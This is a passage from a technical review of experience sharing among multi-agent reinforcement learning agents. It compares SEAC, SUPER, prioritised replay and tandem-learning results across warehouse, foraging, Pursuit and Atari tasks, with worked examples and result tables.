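The critic's update treats the target rᵏ + γV_i(õᵏ) as fixed and adjusts only V_i(oᵏ). In both losses, the part before the sum is ordinary independent learning, and the sum adds teammates' data, scaled by λ. The agents learn independently when λ = 0, and a teammate's transition counts as much as the agent's own when λ = 1, apart from the importance weight.

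In the corridor example, agent 1 moves left from cell 3 to cell 2, and its critic's value estimates are 0.45 for cell 3 and 0.60 for cell 2. With γ = 0.9, the step is worth 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, so the TD error is 0.54 − 0.45 = 0.09 and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the move. At the same time, agent 2 moves right from cell 4 to cell 5. As in the earlier example, agent 1's critic gives that step a TD error of 0.05, and the importance weight is 0.67. With λ = 1, agent 1 also becomes more likely to move right from cell 4, with a strength of 0.67 × 0.05, or about 0.033.

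Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1 in all their main experiments. Performance was similar across a wide range of values and fell only as λ approached 0. They also gave each agent a small bonus for keeping its policy random. That bonus and the different random starting weights stop the agents from becoming identical, even though they train on the same transitions.

The agents used five-step returns and trained on four copies of the environment, so an independent agent learned from 20 of its own transitions per update, while a SEAC agent in a team of four learned from 80. SEAC's weight covers only the first of the five actions, so the mismatch that affects multi-step Q-learning arises here too. The resulting error was probably small because the SEAC agents' policies turned out to be so similar.

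SEAC keeps no replay memory. The agents train on the team's latest experience and then discard it, so the shared data come from teammates' current policies. Its results show how useful a teammate's fresh experience can be, but not how useful that experience is after thousands of updates, and a pooled memory would usually contain such old data. However, a memory can replay a rare success many times, whereas SEAC uses it once.

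### Four test environments

Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC on ten tasks from four environments:

- **Warehouse.** Robots fetch requested shelves, carry them to a goal and then find an empty space to put them back. A robot earns 1 for each delivery and nothing for any step on the way. The score is the team's number of deliveries in 500 steps.
- **Foraging.** Agents and pieces of food each have a level, and a group can pick up a piece only if its members' levels add up to at least the food's level. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The score is the fraction of the food collected. In the cooperative version, every piece needs all the agents.
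- **Predator-prey.** Three predators chase a slow prey that has already learned to flee. They each earn 1 when two or more of them reach it together.
- **StarCraft.** Three marines fight three others under the game's control. The only reward comes at the end, 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat.

Two controls used the same actor-critic method. In *independent actor-critic* (IAC), each agent has its own network and trains only on its own data. In *shared network actor-critic* (SNAC), all agents use one network, which trains on everyone's data. SEAC combines IAC's separate networks with SNAC's shared data. Every result is an average over five seeds.

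Christianos and colleagues also ran QMIX, MADDPG and ROMA, a method that encourages agents to take on different roles. The table gives the final scores, with standard deviations across seeds, for the six tasks where they compared all the methods. ROMA never scored above 0.04.

| Task | SEAC | SNAC | IAC | MADDPG | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 10 × 20, four robots | 23.96 ± 1.92 | 9.53 ± 0.83 | 13.75 ± 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
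| Warehouse, 10 × 11, four robots | 45.11 ± 2.90 | 36.79 ± 2.36 | 40.10 ± 5.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15, three agents | 0.43 ± 0.09 | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.13 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| Foraging, 8 × 8, two agents, cooperative | 0.64 ± 0.08 | 0.38 ± 0.10 | 0.37 ± 0.10 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.31 |
| Predator-prey | 1.93 ± 0.13 | −0.04 ± 0.10 | −0.04 ± 0.13 | 2.04 ± 0.08 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
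| StarCraft, three marines | −0.03 ± 0.03 | −0.14 ± 0.02 | −0.13 ± 0.01 | −0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.00 |

### Where SEAC gained and where it didn't

The two warehouse tasks have the same number of robots and requests, but a robot in the larger warehouse is less likely to bring the right shelf to the goal by accident. In the larger warehouse, SEAC made 74% more deliveries than IAC and two and a half times as many as SNAC. In the smaller one, it made only 12% more than IAC, which is within the variation between seeds. Foraging followed the same pattern. The three methods did about equally well on the easiest task, with two agents and one piece of food. On the 15 × 15 grid, IAC showed no sign of learning during training, while SEAC learned to collect 43% of the food.

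In predator-prey, sharing experience most clearly determined whether the agents learned at all. IAC and SNAC never learned to catch the prey, while SEAC, which shares experience, learned to do so consistently across seeds. But MADDPG did equally well without sharing transitions between agents, so the better training signal from its central critics can sometimes make up for the lack of shared experience.

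QMIX averaged higher on cooperative foraging, 0.79 against 0.64, but its standard deviation was almost four times as large. Four runs near 0.95 and one near 0.2 would give about the same average and standard deviation, so QMIX was probably better in most runs and much worse in at least one.

SEAC's advantage in StarCraft is weak evidence that sharing experience helps agents find rare rewards. None of the methods learned to win, and an average return near zero came from marines that had learned to run away from the enemy.

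The comparison with QMIX and ROMA has a weakness. Both need one reward for the whole team, so Christianos and colleagues gave them the sum of the agents' rewards on tasks that normally reward agents separately. This may make learning harder, because a robot can receive a reward for a delivery on the other side of the warehouse. To check, they trained IAC with the summed reward. It still learned, but they tried this only on the easiest warehouse task.

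The comparison with IAC is fairer. Because computing time was limited, Christianos and colleagues tuned only IAC, and only in the warehouse, and gave SEAC and SNAC the same settings. Any advantage from tuning should therefore have gone to IAC. However, the final scores come from running the best saved model of each seed for 100 episodes. A run that reached a high score and later collapsed would still look good in the table, so the scores are better evidence of what the agents could learn than of how stable they were at the end of training.

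### Do agents do better because they improve together?

Christianos and colleagues suggest that independent agents suffer from learning at different speeds. In the warehouse, a robot that learns early may complete most of the requests and leave little for the others to learn from. In foraging, an agent that is ahead of its teammates learns to collect the food it can pick up alone, since the others can't yet help with the rest. A predator that knows how to approach the prey earns no reward until another predator learns to do the same. A marine whose teammates don't contribute learns to avoid fighting.

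Christianos and colleagues conjecture that sharing experience keeps the agents at a similar skill level, so that each has competent partners throughout training, and that separate networks still let them develop different behaviour where that helps.

The supporting evidence comes mainly from tracking the best and worst robots in each team for about 140 million steps in the larger warehouse. IAC's robots started to improve later than SEAC's and improved at different rates, and the slowest one finished with the lowest score. This fits the explanation but doesn't show what caused what. Robots may fall behind because their partners take all the work, or because they have been unlucky in finding their first rewards. In the second case, more data would help them even if the differences between robots did no harm.

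The importance weights, mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, also fit the account but only weakly support it. They come from one agent on a two-robot warehouse task, and agents that train on the same transitions should end up with similar policies whether or not this is why they score higher.

### The extra data

Each SEAC agent in a team of N processes N times as much data per update as an independent agent, which alone could explain why SEAC learns faster. In the warehouse, SEAC's scores began to rise after about 1/N as many steps as IAC's, which matches the lucky-delivery arithmetic. Christianos and colleagues found that the extra processing increased running time by only 0.4% to 3.9%, depending on the task, because the simulation often took most of the time.

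Extra data explains the final scores less well. SNAC also trains on every agent's data, but it finished below IAC in the warehouse and failed at predator-prey. IAC's scores in the harder warehouse levelled off well below SEAC's, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap.

But SNAC also differs from SEAC in using a single network, which could hold it back. Two robots that see the same thing have the same probabilities of each action, which makes it harder to divide up the work, for example when both start in cell 3 of the corridor and should go to opposite ends. SEAC's agents also explore more varied behaviour, because their networks start from different random weights. SNAC's lower scores show that shared data alone is not enough, but the extra data may still have contributed to SEAC's advantage.

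A control that gave IAC as much data per update as SEAC would separate these explanations better. In a team of four, each independent agent could train on 16 copies of the environment instead of 4, giving it 80 of its own transitions per update. If its final score matched SEAC's, the benefit would come from the amount of data rather than from learning at similar rates. Christianos and colleagues did not run this control. The closest substitute is their Q-learning experiment, in which the agents did use replay memories and trained on equal numbers of samples with or without sharing. Sharing produced smaller gains there, which is consistent with data quantity explaining part of SEAC's success, though Q-learning and actor-critic methods also differ in other ways.

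### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

SEAC is still in use. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) trains agents with SEAC and with independent actor-critic in the warehouse and foraging environments, a search-and-rescue task, and a task where agents hold doors open for each other. Training lasts until the policies settle, or for up to 400 million steps. The paper aims to explain what trained agents do, so it offers no new test of why sharing helps.

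*Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to replay, because its agents train from a shared memory. It extends three single-agent algorithms to groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents and compares them with the originals under the same rewards and training settings. However, each group combines its members' choices into one action, which might cancel out individual mistakes and help the group do better than a single agent, with or without shared experience. The comparison also has no group whose agents keep separate memories, which a direct test of sharing would need.

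Sharing can spread a rare success through a team, but some agent has to find it first. Other research has addressed rare rewards without relying mainly on teammates' transitions. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) gives agents a reward of 1 when they reach a goal state, such as winning a battle, and 0 otherwise. Its method, ICRL, beat MASER, an algorithm designed for sparse rewards that had outperformed QMIX, and the paper attributes this at least partly to better exploration. SEAC's marines never learned to win under a similar reward.

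## Should agents share everything or only selected experiences?

Sharing a small, well-chosen part of the team's experience has usually worked better than sharing all of it. The main evidence comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose SUPER algorithm more than doubled a team's score in a pursuit game by sharing about a tenth of the transitions. Sharing everything in the same game did slightly worse than sharing nothing. But sharing everything has helped in other tasks, and sharing poorly chosen experiences can be worse than not sharing at all.

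### Prioritised replay

SUPER borrows its selection rule from *prioritised experience replay*, a single-agent method that Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2016. Uniform sampling gives every stored transition the same chance, although many have little left to teach. A robot that has crossed the middle of the corridor a thousand times can already estimate the value of those moves accurately, so its TD errors there are close to zero. Prioritised replay draws transitions with large TD errors more often. The probability of drawing transition i is

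$$
P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \varepsilon
$$

where δ_i is the TD error and ε is a tiny constant that gives even a transition with zero error some chance. The exponent α sets how strongly the errors count. (This α is unrelated to the learning rate.) If one transition has an error of 0.30 and another 0.03, the agent draws the first about ten times as often with α = 1, about four times as often with α = 0.6, and equally often with α = 0.

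Recomputing every error after every update would be too slow. Instead, the agent usually gives a new transition the highest priority, so that it draws the transition soon, and updates a transition's priority only when it draws it. Priorities therefore become outdated between draws. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version for language models that lowers a stored attempt's priority as it ages and discards the lowest-priority attempt when the memory is full.

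Uneven sampling can also distort the estimates. In the earlier example, agent 1 waits on its button, agent 2 arrives at the other with a one-in-four chance per step, and the correct value of waiting is about 0.77. The TD error is 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 when the door opens and 0.9 × 0.77 − 0.77, or about −0.08, when it stays shut. These errors cancel on average, so agent 1 has nothing left to learn. But prioritised replay samples the openings more often than they occur, which pushes the estimate above 0.77.

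The remedy is to multiply each update by 1/(N·P(i)), where N is the number of transitions in the memory and P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i. A transition that the agent draws four times as often as under uniform sampling then changes the network a quarter as much each time. Designers often apply only part of this correction. According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), performance can vary with the size of the memory and how the priorities change during training.

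### How SUPER chooses what to send

The name stands for Selective Multi-Agent Prioritized Experience Relay. Each agent has its own network and its own replay memory, and training repeats three steps:

1. The agents act for a few steps, and each stores its own transitions.
2. Each agent picks out the new transitions with the highest TD errors, according to its own network, and sends them to all its teammates. The teammates put them straight into their memories.
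3. Each agent draws a minibatch from its own memory and trains on it.

Steps 1 and 3 are ordinary deep Q-learning, so SUPER can be added to most versions of it. The agents communicate only in step 2, so they don't need a central computer that trains them all.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested three rules for choosing transitions. Each aims to send a fraction β of them, which they call the bandwidth. Under the *quantile rule*, an agent keeps a list of the absolute TD errors of its last k = 1,500 transitions, and sends a new transition if

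$$
|\delta_t| \;\ge\; \text{the } (\beta k)\text{-th largest error in the list}
$$

With β = 0.1, the new error has to be at least as large as the 150th largest. The *Gaussian rule* replaces the list with the mean μ and variance σ² of the recent errors, and sends a transition if

$$
|\delta_t| \;\ge\; \mu + c\,\sigma^2
$$

where c is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability β. The *stochastic rule* sends each transition with a probability that increases with its TD error, so a transition with a large error can still be left out by chance.

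Suppose the last ten errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.90, and β = 0.2. The quantile rule sets the threshold at the second largest error, 0.40. Under the Gaussian rule, μ is 0.19, σ² is about 0.067 and c is 0.84, so the threshold is about 0.25. An agent would send a transition with an error of 0.35 under the Gaussian rule but not under the quantile rule.

The top fifth of a normal distribution starts at μ + cσ, which uses the standard deviation instead of the variance and would give 0.41 here. If the experiments used the printed formula, this may help explain why the Gaussian rule sent far more transitions than intended at low β. Its actual bandwidth never fell much below 0.01. A few extreme TD errors could have had a similar effect, because large errors would then be more common than a normal distribution predicts.

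### What SUPER achieved in Pursuit

In Pursuit, eight agents chase 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16 × 16 grid. When two or more agents surround an evader, each earns 5 and the evader disappears. Each agent also loses 0.1 per step, so a team that catches nothing in a 500-step episode scores about −400.

The comparison team used independent learning with an improved deep Q-network and prioritised replay, and SUPER added only the sharing step. Both trained on minibatches of 32 and made the same number of updates, so SUPER's agents had better data but trained on the same amount. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tuned the training settings for the independent learners and reused them for SUPER, which should have favoured the independent learners.

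They also tested two other games, against opponents they had trained beforehand and then frozen. In Battle, two teams of six fight on a grid, earning 0.2 for a hit and 5 for a kill. In Adversarial Pursuit, eight prey try to avoid four predators and lose 1 each time a predator tags them. The table gives the learning team's total reward, with standard deviations, after 800,000 steps in Pursuit and 300,000 in the others. SUPER's target bandwidth was 0.1.

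| Method | Pursuit | Battle | Adversarial Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 181.4 ± 4.2 | 9.5 ± 0.9 | −719.8 ± 66.8 |
| Share-all | 148.3 ± 9.2 | 9.3 ± 6.6 | −568.9 ± 40.8 |
| SUPER, quantile rule | 454.6 ± 5.9 | 17.1 ± 2.7 | −506.3 ± 35.0 |
| SUPER, Gaussian rule | 373.6 ± 9.2 | 16.3 ± 3.4 | −480.4 ± 15.8 |
| SUPER, stochastic rule | 266.4 ± 85.5 | 7.4 ± 5.6 | −582.6 ± 15.2 |
| Parameter sharing | −139.0 ± 121.1 | 15.2 ± 8.6 | −268.8 ± 60.1 |
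| SEAC | 32.5 ± 70.3 | −2.7 ± 0.0 | −993.4 ± 120.2 |
| MADDPG | −342.2 ± 4.1 | −10.3 ± 0.0 | −1071.7 ± 8.6 |

In Pursuit, the quantile rule raised the score from 181.4 to about 454.5. Share-all, which is equivalent to giving the whole team one global memory, scored slightly below no sharing. Agents that sent a small random fraction of their transitions did not clearly improve on independent learning in Pursuit and did notably badly in Battle, so the choice of transitions matters as well as the number sent.

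Gerstgrasser and colleagues also varied the bandwidth in Pursuit from 0.0001 to 1. After one to two million steps, performance peaked at bandwidths between 0.01 and 0.1. Early in training, even much lower bandwidths helped.

In a team of eight, these settings greatly change how much of an agent's memory is its own data. At a bandwidth of 0.1, an agent receives 0.7 transitions from its teammates for each of its own, so about 59% of its memory is its own data. That share is about 93% at a bandwidth of 0.01 and 12.5% with share-all. The share in minibatches may differ, because prioritised replay doesn't sample evenly from the memory.

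It's unclear how many runs the averages cover, because the paper reports three seeds for every experiment but later describes averages over five. This hardly matters for Pursuit, where the gap between SUPER's quantile rule and no sharing is more than forty times either standard deviation. It matters more for Battle, where the gaps are smaller and some methods' results varied widely.

### SUPER against other algorithms

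Parameter sharing did badly in Pursuit, probably because pursuers have to surround an evader from different sides and sharing a single network makes it harder for them to behave differently. In Adversarial Pursuit it easily beat every version of SUPER, and in Battle it did about as well as the best ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had expected it to be a strong competitor because it often does well in benchmarks. However, it requires one central learner.

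SEAC did worse than independent Q-learning in all three games, although it had beaten independent actor-critic agents in the warehouse and foraging tasks. With longer training in Pursuit, it caught up after about eight million steps, ten times the length of the original run. SEAC discards each transition after one use while the Q-learners keep replaying theirs, so the result is better evidence about the effect of replay than about the effect of sharing.

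MADDPG's score in Pursuit was close to that of a team that catches nothing. It used a fully connected network for technical reasons, while the other methods used a convolutional one, which suits grid images better. The other methods did worse when they used a fully connected network, but still much better than MADDPG.

The stochastic rule was the weakest version of SUPER. In Battle, agents using it scored slightly lower than agents that shared nothing, though the gap was within the variation between runs. Some randomness usually helps in single-agent prioritised replay. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that SUPER differs because a single agent that misses a transition can draw it later, whereas a SUPER agent considers each transition for sending only once. A shared transition also has to get through two random selections, first when the sender chooses it and again when the receiver draws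 it from memory.

SUPER continued to beat independent learning when the opposing team was also learning, and under several learning rates and exploration settings.

### Coordination games and Space Invaders

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used three tasks from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Like Pursuit, these tasks reward agents for working together, but they are simpler games in which each agent must choose between a safe option and a joint one. In Cooperative Mining, agents can collect a more valuable resource if they work together. Stag Hunt offers a large reward for hunting a stag together and a smaller one for hunting alone. Rationalizable Coordination rewards agents for making compatible choices.

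The quantile and Gaussian versions of SUPER beat independent learning in all three, but the paper shows these results only as curves of total reward. Higher total reward could come from better coordination, better movement or faster collection, so these results are weaker evidence about coordination than those from Pursuit, where no pursuer can catch an evader alone.

The SUPER experiments also included a two-player version of the Atari game Space Invaders. Each player normally has a fixed colour, so one player's screen would mean something slightly different to the other. The researchers added a coloured bar to show which player an agent was controlling, and randomly swapped the players between episodes. Both agents then learned to play either colour and could use each other's transitions. As a check, the researchers linked two separate single-player games, and SUPER again did better than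 independent learning.

### Shared Experience Q-Learning

Christianos and colleagues tried a different way of sharing everything, called Shared Experience Q-Learning. In a team of N agents, the algorithm draws M/N transitions uniformly from each agent's memory to make a minibatch of M, and every agent trains on that minibatch. With two agents and a minibatch of 32, each agent would learn from 16 of its own transitions and 16 of its partner's. The independent Q-learners they compared it with trained on 32 of their own.

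The experiments covered two tasks with two agents each, and the results are averages over five seeds. In the 10 × 20 warehouse, sharing considerably reduced the variation between runs but didn't significantly change the average return. In cooperative foraging, sharing significantly raised the average return, which at its best exceeded SEAC's. Both Q-learning methods still varied much more between runs than the actor-critic ones.

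Gerstgrasser and colleagues state in a footnote that this appendix found no improvement from sharing experience in deep Q-learning, and suggest that the agents failed because they shared indiscriminately. But the appendix does report an improvement in foraging, and the footnote is right only about the average return in the warehouse. The two sets of results therefore conflict less over sharing in general than over share-all, which helped in foraging but not in Pursuit.

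### Why the sender's TD error is only a proxy

SUPER computes the TD error with the sender's network, but the receiver is the one that has to learn.

Suppose agent 2 has learned the right-hand end of the corridor well and estimates 0.44 for moving right from cell 4. If the target is 0.45, its TD error for the transition (4, right, 0, 5) is only 0.01, so agent 2 wouldn't send that transition. Agent 1, which has never been there, had an error of 0.25 on the same transition in the earlier example. If agent 2 then moves to the left-hand end, it may send transitions that give it large TD errors but that agent 1 has already learned. Agents that specialise in different parts of a task could learn the most from each other, but in that case the sender's error is also the least reliable guide to what would help the receiver.

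Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic. They consider it justified when agents are symmetric, but don't expect it to work when agents are entirely different. They suggest using each receiver's TD error instead, or training the sender to predict it. The first would need central training, and the second would be difficult because the receivers' networks keep changing.

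Choosing by TD error also biases what the receiver learns. Suppose again that agents are waiting on a button, with a one-in-four chance that the partner arrives. Agent 1 waits 100 times, and the door opens 25 times. Agent 2 does the same in other episodes, then sends agent 1 the quarter of its transitions with the largest errors, which are the 25 openings. Agent 1's memory now holds 125 waits, 50 of which opened the door, so the apparent chance of success is 40% instead of 25%, and the estimated value of waiting rises from 0.77 to about 0.87.

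Even one-step Q-learning needs a correction, because which experiences are shared depends on what happened next. The correction in prioritised replay doesn't help, because it covers only how an agent draws transitions from its memory, not how they were chosen for it. The resulting optimism could be useful in Pursuit if it encourages agents to keep trying to surround evaders until their partners learn to help. The experiments don't show whether this accounts for any of SUPER's gain.

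### Letting the receiver decide

Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested letting the receiver ask for what it needs. Two agents each learned to balance a pole on a separate cart, so neither affected the other and every transition was valid for both. This removes the changing-partner problem and leaves only the question of which transitions to send.

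In Souza and colleagues' experiments, each agent could send its partner up to 128 transitions after each episode. In *focused* sharing, the receiver divides the possible states into bins and requests experience from the bins where it has ten or fewer transitions. An agent was considered to have learned the task once it scored at least 199 out of 200 in ten consecutive episodes. The researchers collected 100 results for each method and recorded a failure to learn as 1,000 episodes.

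| Replay method | What the partner sent | Mean episodes to learn | Failures out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | 318 | 0 |
| Uniform | Random transitions | 318 | 0 |
| Uniform | Transitions from the receiver's unexplored states | 154 | 0 |
| Prioritised | Nothing | 300 | 0 |
| Prioritised | Transitions with high TD errors for the sender | 460 | 26 |
| Prioritised | Both criteria combined | 207 | 5 |

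Focused sharing halved the learning time, while random sharing made no difference. Choosing experiences by the sender's TD error increased the learning time by 53%, and the real increase was larger because the agents that failed might have needed far more than 1,000 episodes.

This signal worked for SUPER. Souza and colleagues think it failed here because newly received transitions enter the memory with the highest priority. A steady stream of them may have kept the agent from replaying older experience before the memory discarded it. The agents also received a lot of borrowed data early on. If a pole falls after 20 steps, the agent adds 20 transitions of its own and may receive 128 from its partner. Unlike SUPER, this method chooses from the sender's whole memory after every episode, so it can send the same surprising transitions repeatedly.

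In tests of focused sharing with up to ten agents, the median learning time fell from 254 episodes for one agent to 111 for two and 99 for four, then rose to 123 for ten. Most of the benefit came from adding the first partner. Each sender could share at most 128 transitions per episode, but there was no limit on the total an agent could receive.

Lahire (2024), in *Samples Sharing and Prioritization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent in Pursuit choose which shared transitions to learn from. At each update, each agent's memory supplies 32 random transitions, which makes 256 candidates for a team of eight. The learning agent computes its own TD error for each candidate and keeps 32, favouring those with large errors. The errors are therefore up to date and specific to that agent.

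Over ten seeds, this method scored much higher than independent learning. Lahire also compared it with parameter sharing and with separate networks that draw uniformly from one common memory. The study, which Lahire describes as work in progress, covers one game and gives the results only as a bar chart. It doesn't include SUPER, so it can't show whether receivers choose experiences better than senders do. The method needs much more communication, because each agent must look at 224 of its teammates' transitions to train on 32.

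The tests of SUPER and Lahire's method used only tasks in which each agent earns its own reward. When the whole team gets a single reward, an agent also has to work out whose action earned it. Lahire suspects that sharing would help less in such tasks, because a transition taken out of its context makes this harder.

### Choosing by physical effect

Agents can also select transitions without using TD errors. Dahal and Vaezi (2025), in *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, trained simulated mobile-phone base stations with a method called SMART. Two neighbouring stations each served three moving users. Each station could adjust the power for each user and the direction of the radio beam, but a strong signal in one cell interferes with users in the other.

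Each station calculated how much interference its users received from the neighbouring cell, and shared a transition only if the interference was above −110 dBm, roughly the level of background noise. Stations shared about 25% of their transitions. The network still reached 98% of the data rate it achieved when stations shared every transition, and both methods did better than no sharing.

The threshold also appears in the reward. A station earns a reward based on the quality of its users' signals, but receives a penalty of 100 if interference exceeds −110 dBm or a signal becomes too weak. The stations therefore mostly shared their failures. This may be sensible here, since the shared transitions show when the stations disturb each other, and each station can learn to handle the rest alone. SMART shows that selection can reduce communication with little loss in performance, but unlike SUPER,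 it did not beat share-all on the final score.

### When does sharing everything help?

Sharing all experience has had mixed results in Q-learning. The table compares it with no sharing and gives the fraction of an agent's sampled data that would be its own if it sampled evenly from the shared experience.

| Task | Agents sharing | Own-data share | Share-all compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
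| Pursuit | 8 | 12.5% | Slightly worse |
| Battle | 6 | 17% | About the same, more variable |
| Adversarial Pursuit | 8 | 12.5% | Better |
| Warehouse | 2 | 50% | Same average, less variable |
| Cooperative foraging | 2 | 50% | Better |
| Base stations | 2 | 50% | Better |

Extra training can't explain these differences, because the minibatch stayed the same size and each borrowed transition replaced one of the agent's own. The choice of transitions therefore matters more. A larger minibatch would let agents learn from their teammates without giving up their own data, but the share-all experiments did not test this.

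Team size probably explains part of the pattern, since share-all never lowered the average score in teams of two. An agent in a team of two still trains on half its own data, whereas an agent in a team of eight may train on little of its own. Share-all also replaces old transitions in memory faster. If each memory in Pursuit holds 120,000 transitions, as the settings suggest, an independent agent's memory covers its last 120,000 steps, but with share-all it covers only the last 15,000.

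The replay method also differed. Shared Experience Q-Learning drew equal numbers of transitions from every agent, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues used prioritised replay in their share-all runs, so each agent more often replayed the transitions on which its errors were largest. These could easily have been teammates' transitions that were unfamiliar to it but not useful.

Team size can't explain the result in Adversarial Pursuit, where eight prey benefited from sharing everything, but the task may matter. A prey mainly has to avoid predators, and what works for one works for the others, whatever they are doing. In Pursuit, the pursuers have to approach from different sides. Each agent's reward depends on where its partners are, which its transitions record only if the partners are nearby. Parameter sharing had its best result relative to the other methods in Adversarial Pursuit and a very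 poor one in Pursuit. Sharing parameters and sharing all experience both push agents to learn the same things, which helps when they should all behave alike.

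## What goes wrong when most of an agent's samples come from others?

An agent that trains mostly on other agents' data can end up worse than one that trains alone, because it rarely gets to correct its own mistakes. The best evidence comes from groups of networks that take turns playing a single-agent game, so it applies to teams only indirectly. A few agents may also supply most of the shared data. When teammates record the same event at the same moment, their samples carry less information than the same number of independent samples.

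### Mistakes that only the learner makes

Suppose agent 1's network estimates a value of 0.65 for staying in cell 4 of the corridor and 0.55 for moving right. The estimate for moving right is correct, but the value of staying should be only 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.50, because staying delays the same reward by a step. Agent 1 therefore stays when it should move.

If agent 1 learns only from its own data, it soon corrects the mistake. Each time it stays, it records (4, stay, 0, 4). The target is 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, below the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update lowers the estimate by 1%, so after 17 updates it falls below 0.55 and agent 1 starts moving right.

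Suppose agent 1 shares a pooled memory with nine teammates that always move right from cell 4. If all ten visit the cell equally often, only a tenth of the entries from that cell are agent 1's, and only those record a stay. Correcting agent 1's overestimate of staying then takes about ten times as many updates, and agent 1 keeps staying in the meantime. An agent tests its own network's overestimates by acting on them, while its teammates mostly test the overestimates in their own networks.

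A neural network's estimate for staying can also get worse in the meantime, because updates for moving right change it too. If the data contain few examples of staying, the estimate can rise faster than the occasional corrections lower it.

### Tandem learning

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied the extreme case, in which an agent has no data of its own, in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of deep Q-networks on Atari games, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent never played during training, but learned from the same minibatches in the same order. This setup is called *tandem learning*, after the tandem bicycle.

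The passive agent generally did much worse, although the data were good enough for the active agent to learn from. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average over 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some actions, and the error grew during training.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested several explanations:

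- **Bad targets.** A Q-network's targets depend on its own estimates, so its errors can feed on themselves. When the passive agent used the active agent's targets instead, it stopped overestimating, but its scores improved only a little.
- **Too little training.** Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse.
- **Different starting points.** In another experiment, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original and let it generate data for the copy. The copy began with a good policy and trained on data from that same policy, yet its scores collapsed in all but the easiest games.
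- **Missing actions.** When the active agent explored more randomly, the passive agent's scores came closer to the active agent's. A larger memory also helped, though it mostly delayed the decline.

These results suggest that the problem comes from training a neural network on data that contain too few of the actions it misjudges. In a further test, the passive agent used all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only its own last layer. It performed as well as the active agent, presumably because it had less freedom to generalise wrongly.

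The researchers also let both agents play and store their own data, and trained the passive one on a mixture of both. With 10–20% of its own data, the gap shrank substantially, and with half it disappeared. If agents pool their data equally, each agent's own share is half in a team of two and 10–20% in a team of five to ten. The result with half agrees with the Q-learning experiments, in which sharing everything never lowered the average score of a two-agent team. However, the passive agent in this test borrowed from a single other agent, while a member of a large team borrows from many.

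### The curse of diversity

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, studied groups of ten networks, called *ensembles*, that share one memory. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks one member to play, and all ten train on the resulting data, so each generates about a tenth of the data it learns from. The hope is that ten different policies will explore more widely than one.

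Lin and colleagues compared individual members of an ensemble with a single agent that generated all of its own data and had the same total amount of it. They used 55 Atari games and four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The ensemble members did worse in most of the games and on three of the four robots. Lin and colleagues call this loss the *curse of diversity*.

Combining the ten policies often hid the problem. In Atari the members voted on each action, and for the robots the algorithm averaged the members' actions. This greatly improved many scores, sometimes enough to make up for the whole loss. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its individual members scored well below that agent. Robots in a team can't normally combine policies this way, since each has to act on its own policy.

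To find the cause, Lin and colleagues adapted tandem learning. An active agent played 90% of the episodes and a passive one played 10%, and both trained on identical minibatches from a shared memory. Apart from their random starting weights, the agents differed only in how much of the data each had generated. The passive agent did much worse than the active one, and the gap was about as large as the earlier gap between the ensemble members and the single agent. Games with a large gap in one experiment tended to have a large gap in the other.

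Individual ensemble members did better than the passive agent in this test, even though their data came from more policies. Lin and colleagues think this is because ten policies cover more of the game than two. Diverse data can therefore both help and harm the same agent.

They then looked for ways to remove the harm:

| Change | Effect on individual members | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger memory, four robots | Narrowed the gap on Humanoid and Walker, but a gap remained on Ant | No consistent remedy |
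| Larger memory, four Atari games | The gap mostly remained; in Amidar it closed because the single agent got much worse | Needs much more storage |
| Smaller ensemble | Better scores | Voting helped less |
| Members share some network layers | Better scores | Voting helped less |
| Each network also learns to predict the other members' values | Better scores in both domains; on Humanoid the gap fell from about 3,000 points to about 500 | Needs separate networks, which is costly if they are large |

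The last method, CERL, leaves the members' data unchanged. Every network gets extra outputs that estimate the other members' values, which probably improves the features it uses to estimate its own. For the Atari networks, the extra outputs added at most 5% to the number of parameters.

### How far this applies to teams

The agents in these experiments took turns in a single-agent game and never played together, and in ordinary tandem learning one of them never played at all. Teams differ from this setup in ways that could make the problem milder or worse.

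A team of ten produces ten transitions per step, so each agent gathers as much experience as it would alone, whereas each member of an ensemble of ten gathers only a tenth as much as a single agent would. Pooling does dilute a team agent's own data. With a minibatch of 32, it trains on about three of its own transitions per update instead of 32. A larger minibatch, as SEAC in effect uses, avoids this drop.

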